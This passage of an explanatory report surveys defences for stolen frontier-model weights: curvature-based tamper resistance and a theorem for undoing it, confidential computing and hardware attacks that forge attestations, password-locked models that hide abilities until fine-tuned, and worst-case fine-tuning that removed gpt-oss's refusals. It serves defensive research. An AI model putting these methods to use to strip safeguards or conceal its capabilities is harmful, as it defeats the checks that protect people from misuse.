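Eventually the updates get so small that the computer rounds them away. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 changes nothing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below 10⁻⁶. They therefore suggest starting with an *α* of about a million, which should leave the attacker no learning rate that is both stable and large enough for the model to learn.

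### How SpecDef changes a real model

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large grid of weights. Any such grid amounts to a rotation, a stretch by different amounts in different directions, and another rotation. The amounts of stretch are its singular values. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, changes them in three steps:

1. Choose a few layers and calculate their singular values.
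2. Multiply the largest ones in each layer by *α*.
3. Next to each altered layer, insert a new one that shrinks the same directions by *α*.

If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and *α* is 1,000, the altered layer stretches them by 3,000 and 1. The inserted layer then multiplies them by 0.001 and 1, which restores the original result. SpecDef needs the extra layer because most models apply a nonlinear function between layers, and scaling on one side of that function doesn't generally cancel scaling on the other.

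Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved a lower limit on the resulting curvature:

greatest curvature ≥ *σ*(before) × *σ*(layer) × *σ*(after) × cos *θ*₁ × cos *θ*₂

Here *σ*(layer) is the altered layer's largest singular value, and the other two *σ* terms are singular values from the rest of the calculation. The cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up with that calculation. If either cosine is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, which is a reason to alter several layers and many singular values. In small test networks, raising one layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 increased the greatest curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

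The developer does this once, before release. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model, took under 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs tens of thousands of simulated attack steps. Even with *α* set to a billion, scores on four general tests changed by at most one point.

### Measured resistance

The main test applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model already treated with ELM, an unlearning method. The researchers altered 25 singular values in each of five layers, then fine-tuned the model on WMDP-Bio questions for up to 510 steps. They stopped a run early if the score passed 60% or the model broke, meaning its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had doubled. The table gives average final scores over three runs.

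| Learning rate | No SpecDef | *α* = 1,000 | *α* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 62% after 120 steps | 42%, at least one run broke | 20%, all broke |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66% after 26 steps | 24%, all broke | 22%, all broke |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 65% after 33 steps | 22%, all broke | 19%, all broke |

With *α* at 10,000, the models broke after 10 to 13 steps on average. Every earlier defence in the same study failed at at least one of the learning rates tested.

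SpecDef needed a much higher *α* to protect refusals. An unaltered Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on harmful requests at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, reached the target harmfulness of 0.6 in 293 steps. With *α* at 1,000, the runs stopped after an average of 33 steps with an average harmfulness of 0.67, although at least one of the models broke. With *α* at 10,000 and a rate of 10⁻⁵, the average harmfulness was 0.27, but the spread between runs implies that one of the three scored about 0.78. All the models broke at every learning rate only when *α* was a million, and harmfulness was then below 0.05.

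A setting that is too low can therefore help the attacker, because it makes the slopes larger without making training unstable. The same thing happened with gpt-oss-20b. An attack using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, took 580 steps on the unaltered model at the lowest learning rate. With *α* at 1,000, the runs ended after 16 steps with a higher average score, though again at least one model broke. With *α* at 10,000, every run broke the model. A developer would have to test each model to find a safe setting.

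Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tried three update rules that take curvature into account. The most effective, Muon, still broke every model once *α* reached 100,000. SpecDef also worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. After a developer's method removed nudity from the model, LoRA fine-tuning brought back an average of 311 instances of nudity across 205 images. An earlier defence, IMMA, cut this to 128, and SpecDef cut it to zero.

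In these tests, a broken model counts as a success for the defence, but as with SEAM, the thief still has the original file and can try again. The language-model tests also mostly used attacks of a few hundred steps, so they provide little evidence about whether the defence would hold against someone who trains at a very low learning rate for weeks.

### The limiting theorem

The same paper proves how cheaply a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defence. Let *M* be the largest singular value in any of the model's layers. For any whole number *k*, the attacker can produce a model with the same outputs and a largest singular value of at most

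*M*^(1/*k*),

at the price of making the model about *k* times as large. If *M* is a million, a model twice as large brings it down to 1,000, and one six times as large brings it down to 10.

The developer gains little by choosing a bigger multiplier. Raising *M* from a million to a trillion only increases the size the attacker needs from 6 times to 12 times. By contrast, making a password hash a million times slower makes every guess take a million times as long.

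The argument that this affects a whole class of defences depends on another theorem in the paper, which shows that a developer can raise curvature without limit, while leaving the model's outputs unchanged, only by changing the weight matrices. The proof assumes that inputs have a limited size and that the fixed functions between layers don't greatly magnify what passes through them. Real language models roughly fit these assumptions, since every token's starting numbers come from a finite table, but attention and some other components require further technical conditions. The attacker must also have the complete weights and understand how the defence works.

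Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested the theorem on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of fine-tuning. Applying SpecDef to all its layers more than doubled its size, to 876 million parameters. The table shows how much larger the attacker then had to make the model to restore fast training.

| *α* | Further increase in size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
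| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

In the case with the largest overhead, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This would add little to a serious attacker's costs. By the earlier estimate, 100 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters cost about 30 cents, so the same number of steps on a model 20 times as large would cost about $6. For a frontier model, the extra memory would mainly hamper attackers without their own data centres.

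An attacker may need even less effort than this to defeat SpecDef, because it does not hide its changes and, according to the paper, there is a more direct way to reverse them. But the theorem also applies to versions that hide their changes better, as long as they slow training by raising curvature.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also make the broader claim that the attack works against any open-weight safety method that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. This claim is less secure, because they rule out dead ends and distance by citing earlier research rather than by proving that neither could work. The theorem doesn't directly cover data filtering, although Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used similar mathematics in their objection to filtering. It also doesn't rule out defences that don't depend on training speed, such as encryption or hardware that runs only approved software.

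### Slowing only harmful training

SpecDef interferes with all fine-tuning, harmful or harmless. A follow-up, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, 2026), aims to control curvature for a chosen kind of data. In principle, a developer could then slow training on weapons biology while still letting a customer fine-tune the model on legal documents. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack, so the guarantees may not cover a thief who trains in some other way.

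*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November 2026, argues that curvature is only half of what a developer needs to control. Earlier work had tried to raise the condition number *κ*, which is the highest curvature divided by the lowest. In the example above, *b* has a curvature of 10,000 and *c* has a curvature of 1, so *κ* is 10,000 if the attacker trains just those two. The usual argument relies on this formula for a bowl-shaped loss:

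(distance from the best weights after *t* steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/*κ*)^*t* × (distance at the start)²

A high *κ* makes the right-hand side shrink slowly, but the true distance can shrink much faster. If *c* already has the right value, the attacker only has to train *b* and can finish in one step, even though *κ* is still 10,000.

The paper therefore derives limits in the other direction. For a low learning rate, and again for a bowl-shaped loss, the simplified result is

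gap after *t* steps ≥ (1 − 1/*κ*)^*t* × (gap at the start) − (*η*/2) × (weighted sum of squared slopes),

where the gap is how far the harmful loss is above its minimum. To keep the gap large, the developer needs a high condition number and small slopes along the attacker's path. A region with small slopes is a plateau, where each step of training achieves little.

The paper's method, BECON, trains a model with the loss

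(loss on refusals) + *λ*₁ × (attacker's gain from one step) + *λ*₂ × *s*(min) − *λ*₃ × *s*(max).

BECON measures the attacker's gain by moving the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the harmful loss and checking how far that loss falls. Penalising the fall creates the plateau. To estimate the condition number, it divides a batch of harmful examples into groups and computes the squared length of each group's slope. The smallest and largest of these, *s*(min) and *s*(max), stand in for the lowest and highest curvature, which would take too long to compute in a large model. The last term steepens the loss for one group of harmful examples while the plateau term flattens it, so the developer has to balance the two.

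The plateau term provides most of the protection. In one test, 20% of the examples in a customer's fine-tuning data were harmful, and the rest were school math problems. After fine-tuning on this data, an ordinary Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. The condition-number terms alone cut this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

A thief would train only on harmful examples. The next table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after LoRA attacks of different lengths.

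| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON protects the model very well at first, but most of the protection is gone after 50 passes. A higher learning rate also weakens the protection. In the five-pass attack, the harmful share rose from 1.0% at a rate of 10⁻⁵ to 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 54.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

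BECON also helped unlearning last longer. The researchers applied NPO, an unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on WMDP-Bio material. After three passes, its score on the test had risen from 26% to 51% without BECON but stayed at 26% with it. When they retrained on 60 examples, the scores were 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

Rewriting the weights makes the model somewhat less capable for ordinary users. BECON lowered Llama-2-7B's score on ARC, a test of school science, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and its MMLU score by half a point. Customers could still fine-tune the model for harmless work. After fine-tuning, it sorted news stories more accurately than the unmodified model (88.5% against 84.1%) but did worse at mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%).

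### Accidents and unskilled attackers

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from security, where someone is. They recommend curvature control only for safety. With SpecDef, a business customer could no longer weaken a model's refusals by accident, because the model would visibly break first. But the customer could not fine-tune the model for its own work either, so BECON is better suited to safety. In the mixed-data test, BECON kept most of the refusals while the customer's training still succeeded.

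Blocking all fine-tuning is much less of a drawback for a model that its developer never intends to publish. SpecDef takes seconds to apply, and altering a few layers adds little to the compute needed to run a large model. A thief who knew only the standard fine-tuning tools would get a broken model within a dozen steps and might not understand why. This would hinder an amateur with a leaked copy until someone more skilled restored the model and shared it.

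SpecDef does nothing against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, because the altered model gives the same outputs as the original.

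## Making stolen weights unusable without a secret key

A safeguard built into the weights still leaves a thief with a complete, working model. Stolen password hashes are harder to crack if they were made with a pepper, a secret value stored separately from them. A developer can try to keep something a thief needs separate from the weights in the same way, by encrypting them, holding back some of the model's layers, or training the model to work properly only with a secret input.

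### Encrypting the stored weights

The simplest design is for the developer to encrypt the file that holds the weights and store the key, a random number, elsewhere. A thief who takes only the file gets what looks like random noise. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so trying them all at 10 billion a second would take more than 10⁵⁹ years. As with a password hash, a nearly correct guess gives no sign that it is close.

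Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) allows encrypted weights to stay in ordinary cloud storage, which can be less secure than the servers that run the model. If the developer learns that the encrypted file has leaked, it can encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy the old key. The stolen file is then permanently unusable unless the thief already has the old key.

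A model can't compute with weights encrypted in this way, so a server has to decrypt them first. The decrypted weights of a popular model stay in memory all day, where anyone with enough control over an ordinary server can read them. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated a related danger on workstation graphics chips, where a hostile program could extract weights from a language model running on the same chip.

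### How a chip earns the key

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected area of a chip, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The hardware stops the operating system and the server's administrators from reading the enclave's memory. Before it receives the key, the enclave has to prove what software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same exchange:

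1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key on a key server, with a list of the software and hardware that may receive it.
2. An enclave starts on the machine that will run the model and loads the approved program. The encrypted weights can be copied in at any time, since they are unreadable.
3. The key server's checking program sends the enclave a random number that it will never use again.
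4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
5. The chip hashes the enclave's software and signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and the public key. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The key server checks the signature, the random number and the hash. If they all match, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
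7. The enclave recovers the model's key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old attestation. The server also withholds the key if the machine has unexpected firmware or disabled security features. Since AI chips do most of a model's arithmetic, recent NVIDIA chips have their own protected mode and supply separate attestation evidence. The processor and the AI chip encrypt everything they send each other.

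A thief who copies the disk gets encrypted weights, and the thief's own computer should fail the checks in step 6. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware in this way, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### The cost in speed

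On current hardware, confidential computing can run models with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same NVIDIA B200 chips with the protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) did the same on one H100, an older chip, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The table shows how much each system's output per second fell with the protection on.

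| Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Four B200s running a 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s running the same model | about 3% |
| One B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% |
| One H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model | 15% |
| One H100 running a 30-billion-parameter model | 17% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith give higher figures for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed instead of the faster one.

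Almost all of the slowdown comes from communication. In one test, each instruction sent to the B200 took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and the software sent about 185 instructions for every round of tokens. That added 185 × 12 ≈ 2,200 microseconds to a round that had taken 4,500, which cut the speed by a third. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. A different software fix reduced the slowdown on a single chip to below 1% for most workloads. With several chips, the traffic between them also needs encrypting, which explains why training slows down more.

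Confidential computing also makes loading weights much slower. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an H100 repeatedly swapping models in and out of memory produced 45–70% more output with the protection off. A developer that keeps one large model loaded would mostly avoid this slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they made like-for-like comparisons and also published unfavorable results. They did not test whether the protection works.

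### Attacks on the hardware

Several teams have broken this protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to extract the key that signs attestations on fully updated Intel machines. With that key, they could forge attestations for a machine with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting evidence from a different computer. A key server that relied on these checks would send the model's key to an attacker.

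*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller device built from $159 of parts. The device drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the machine keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used this to forge an attestation on Intel's system. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install the device and can do the rest through software. *DDRop* lists data-centre technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access.

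Other attacks require control of the software that manages the server, but no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) let such an attacker read and change the protected memory of AMD's system or forge its attestations. *SKYFALL* also recovers data from AMD's protected machines, by exploiting traces left in the processor's cache. These attacks are more worrying for a developer with a well-guarded data centre, because confidential computing is meant to protect data from attackers who control the server's software.

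Physical tampering with chips may also be less of a problem than it sounds. A key server that accepts any genuine chip would accept one that a thief had bought and tampered with at home. To prevent this, some users have begun to release secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure, as Chuang and colleagues describe. A frontier developer knows which machines it uses, so it could keep such a list fairly easily.

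The manufacturers do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said after TEE.fail that it still considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. But RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves that resist physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. These processors would need locked rooms and trusted staff around them to meet that requirement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that NVIDIA's part of the system is hard for outsiders to assess because it is proprietary and very complex.

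The connection to the enclave can also be a weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert some attested connections to a compromised machine, even though the client had checked a genuine machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

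### Keeping part of the model elsewhere

Another approach is to split the model, running most of its layers on ordinary hardware and the rest on a better-guarded machine. A thief who breaks into the ordinary hardware gets a model with layers missing. Much of this research concerns phones and other devices that customers own, whose secure enclaves are too small and slow for a whole language model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews systems including DarkneTZ, which puts only the layers judged sensitive in the enclave.

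A missing layer is much easier to replace than a missing key, because an approximate layer is still useful. The thief can fill the gap with new layers and train only those layers until the model predicts text well again. If the thief can also send requests to the real model, its answers make good training data.

Suppose a thief steals 95% of a model with a trillion parameters and needs a billion tokens of text to rebuild the rest. By the formula for training compute, this takes at most

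6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about $12,500 at the prices used earlier. Training the whole model on 10 trillion tokens would cost 10,000 times as much. The billion tokens are only an assumption, and the true number would depend on which layers were missing and how many. But the developer would have to hold back enough of the model to make rebuilding it nearly as expensive as starting again.

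The thief may be able to start the missing layers from a public model's weights instead of random ones. Many private models are adapted from public ones, so the public model's layers are a good first approximation of the missing ones. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing ways of splitting a model did not deliver the promised security against attackers who had a public pretrained model.

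Li and colleagues decide how to split the model before training, so that everything private ends up in small added pieces that stay in the enclave. They report the same protection as putting the whole model in the enclave, with a tenth of the computation. This suits a company whose secret is a modest adaptation of a public model, but not a frontier developer, whose pretrained model is itself secret and has no public part that can safely be left outside. Splitting the model also has little advantage in a data centre if an AI chip can protect the whole model with a 1.5–3% loss of speed.

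### Models that need a password

A developer can also leave the model whole and train it to hide its abilities from anyone without a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities. A thief who has all the weights but not the password faces the same task as the testers.

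For each request *x*, the researchers trained the model on two examples:

- *x* alone, followed by a weak model's answer.
- The password, *x* and the password again, followed by a strong model's answer.

For instance, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one unless it saw the password.

Fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

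An attacker without good examples can have the model attempt problems and then train it on its best attempts. In one version, researchers ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of its ability to program and to criticise code. It worked badly for mathematics because the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. A thief might have similar trouble recovering abilities beyond those of any person or model that could supply examples.

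Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether a lock is harder to remove if the model has it from the start. They trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but all of them unlocked eventually. None of these locks was designed to resist fine-tuning. A developer could combine one with a method that was, such as SEAM, though the combination would probably share that method's weaknesses.

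### Locking the weights by transforming them

More recent locks alter the weights and use an enclave to store the information needed to reverse the change. The enclave does the smaller computations, while an ordinary AI chip does the large multiplications with the altered weights. The simplest alteration is to shuffle the rows. If a layer's rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and its input is (1, 1), the correct output is (3, 7). With the rows swapped, the chip computes (7, 3), and the enclave swaps the numbers back. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, two designs from 2024, use shuffles of this kind.

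The number of possible orders for a layer with 4,096 rows is about 13,000 digits long, so a thief cannot try them all. But reordering the rows doesn't change their contents. If the developer adapted the model from a public one, a thief could work out the order by matching each stolen row to the public row it most resembles.

Later designs disguise the weights in more complicated ways, but new attacks have followed. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke one design, ArrowCloak, by exploiting regularities that its transformation left in the weights. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented an attack on a range of earlier schemes. These attacks aim to recover the original weights, so they are a more direct threat than fine-tuning, which only produces a substitute.

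The designs have little room to improve because disguising the weights and correcting the outputs must take less computation than the multiplication. Otherwise, the enclave might as well do the multiplication itself. Some designs save time by preparing random masks in advance, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found weaknesses in those too.

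### Computing without revealing the weights

In theory, cryptography could protect the weights while a model runs on a machine that the thief controls completely. One method is program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code can't be understood. Under the strongest definition, someone who has the program can learn only what they could learn by running it. If a developer obfuscated the model and its filters together this way, a thief could send it requests but couldn't remove the filters or fine-tune the weights.

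Perfect obfuscation would let someone run a program without learning anything from its code beyond what its outputs reveal. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible under widely accepted assumptions. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one was obfuscated. This does not by itself guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden, and known constructions are far too slow for anything as large as a language model. Even with perfect obfuscation, a thief who can run the model could search unmonitored for prompts that get past its filters, or train a copy of the model on its answers.

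Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. As a toy example, suppose encrypting a number means multiplying it by a secret 7. Then 2 becomes 14 and 3 becomes 21. A computer that doesn't know the secret can add these to get 35, and the owner divides by 7 to get 5. Real schemes are much harder to break and also support multiplication, so in principle they can run a whole model. If the weights were encrypted in this way, a thief could run the model, but its answers would be encrypted, and only the developer would have the key to decrypt them.

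Current systems mostly solve a different problem, which is to hide a customer's prompt from a company that can read its own weights. *Cachemir* (2026) tested one on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a single A100 chip. Its settings give an idea of the overhead. Each encrypted block consists of two lists of 65,536 numbers, with up to 1,763 bits per number, and holds 32,768 ordinary values. That comes to

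2 × 65,536 × 1,763 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 7,050 bits per value,

about 440 times the 16 bits that a weight normally takes. If a developer encrypted the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model at this size, they would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes. The computation would slow down as well, since every multiplication becomes a long series of operations on these lists.

Adding more chips does not always increase speed. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight RTX 5090 cards than on four because the links between them were too slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet usable at the scale and speed AI models require.

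### Who can still get at the key

An attacker who has permission to use the key does not need to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that stores both the encrypted weights and the key with its cloud provider. Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the rule about who may use the key, and decrypt the weights without involving an enclave.

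The developer can run its own key server instead, but then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. For very dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave has to load the weights, which would give an intruder less time to use a stolen account or a forged attestation.

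The program inside the enclave needs as much care as the key, because it decrypts the weights and a malicious version could send them out. An attestation proves that the approved program is running, but it can't prove that the program is safe. If an attacker tampers with the computers that build the program before anyone approves it, the key server will give the key to the attacker's version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that several parties build the program independently and compare the results.

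Unencrypted copies of the weights may also remain from training, and a thief who finds one can bypass the enclave. The developer can destroy those copies or train inside enclaves too, with the 10–13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a compromised key administrator, vulnerable code in the enclave and physical attacks from its system's protections. An insider with the right permissions could exploit any of these. Changing the key does not protect decrypted weights that have already leaked.

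## What an assume-breach standard for frontier models would require

Encryption keeps stolen weights useless only while the thief lacks the key. An assume-breach standard would require developers to plan for that protection to fail and to show in advance how much harm a thief could do with the working model. No major law or company policy requires this in full, though some contain parts of it.

### What the laws require

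Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers theft and safeguards in separate commitments (GPAI means general-purpose AI). To prevent theft, a company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state groups. The code describes a non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to Nevo's figure for a crime syndicate. The company must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights and encrypt stored copies. A model is exempt from these security duties if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

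The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". For an open-weight model, those attacks have to include fine-tuning by anyone. A company that keeps its weights private could argue that only attacks through its own fine-tuning service count, because the Code does not explicitly require safeguards to survive a theft.

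Its reporting rules come closer to an assume-breach standard. A company must compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses when its capabilities are fully elicited. The company must also give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, which is roughly what a thief would have after a little fine-tuning.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Developers must publish frameworks that describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers stolen weights only if the theft "results in death, bodily injury"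 or similar harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Legislators dropped third-party audits from the final version but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Here too, unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki). Neither state requires safeguards to keep working after the weights are stolen.

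### What the company policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closest to stating the goal. In its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also mentions modified weights.

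A safeguard that survived fine-tuning could support such an argument. But the only specific remedy for theft in the policy at this threshold is security at about RAND's SL4. The measures at this threshold are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treat misuse and theft separately, and neither requires a closed model's safeguards to keep working after a theft. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares these versions with the EU Code.

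### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The nearest precedent for an assume-breach test is OpenAI's work before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version to be as dangerous as they could make it, whereas developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the released model refused harmful requests.

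OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used the company's reinforcement-learning software. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities.

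The researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked on specialist biology questions. Some of the training material was laboratory protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

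They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Test | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
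| The same tests, against open-weight models | Generally the best, but often by little or nothing |
| Biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional hacking challenges | Below o3, and within the margin of error of gpt-oss before the training |
| Simulated computer networks | No model broke in without hints |

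The hacking training achieved little because the original model had never refused these tasks and web search seldom helped. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

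According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

gpt-oss passed because its abilities were limited. Its refusals had almost disappeared, and the researchers didn't measure how small a budget would have been enough to remove them. Data filtering had no visible effect either. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without those cuts. This was much milder than O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which tried to remove the dangerous documents altogether.

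A more capable model would have been less likely to meet this standard. When Wallace and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Someone who stole its weights could presumably have removed its refusals in the same way.

### Gaps in the tests, and whether others repeated them

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try to teach the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm. This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their finding that the release added little risk, but it does not show how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms.

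Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that attackers can also merge models, prune weights or alter a model's internal states, and that nobody has settled which of these a worst-case test should include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that such tests must involve malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

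Comparing each release with existing models can also let the total danger keep growing, because every new model passes if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of deliberate tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

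In November 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which describes worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. It gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The account of this release doesn't mention whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

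Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version measured how much hacking ability the company had removed, but not how much an attacker could restore.

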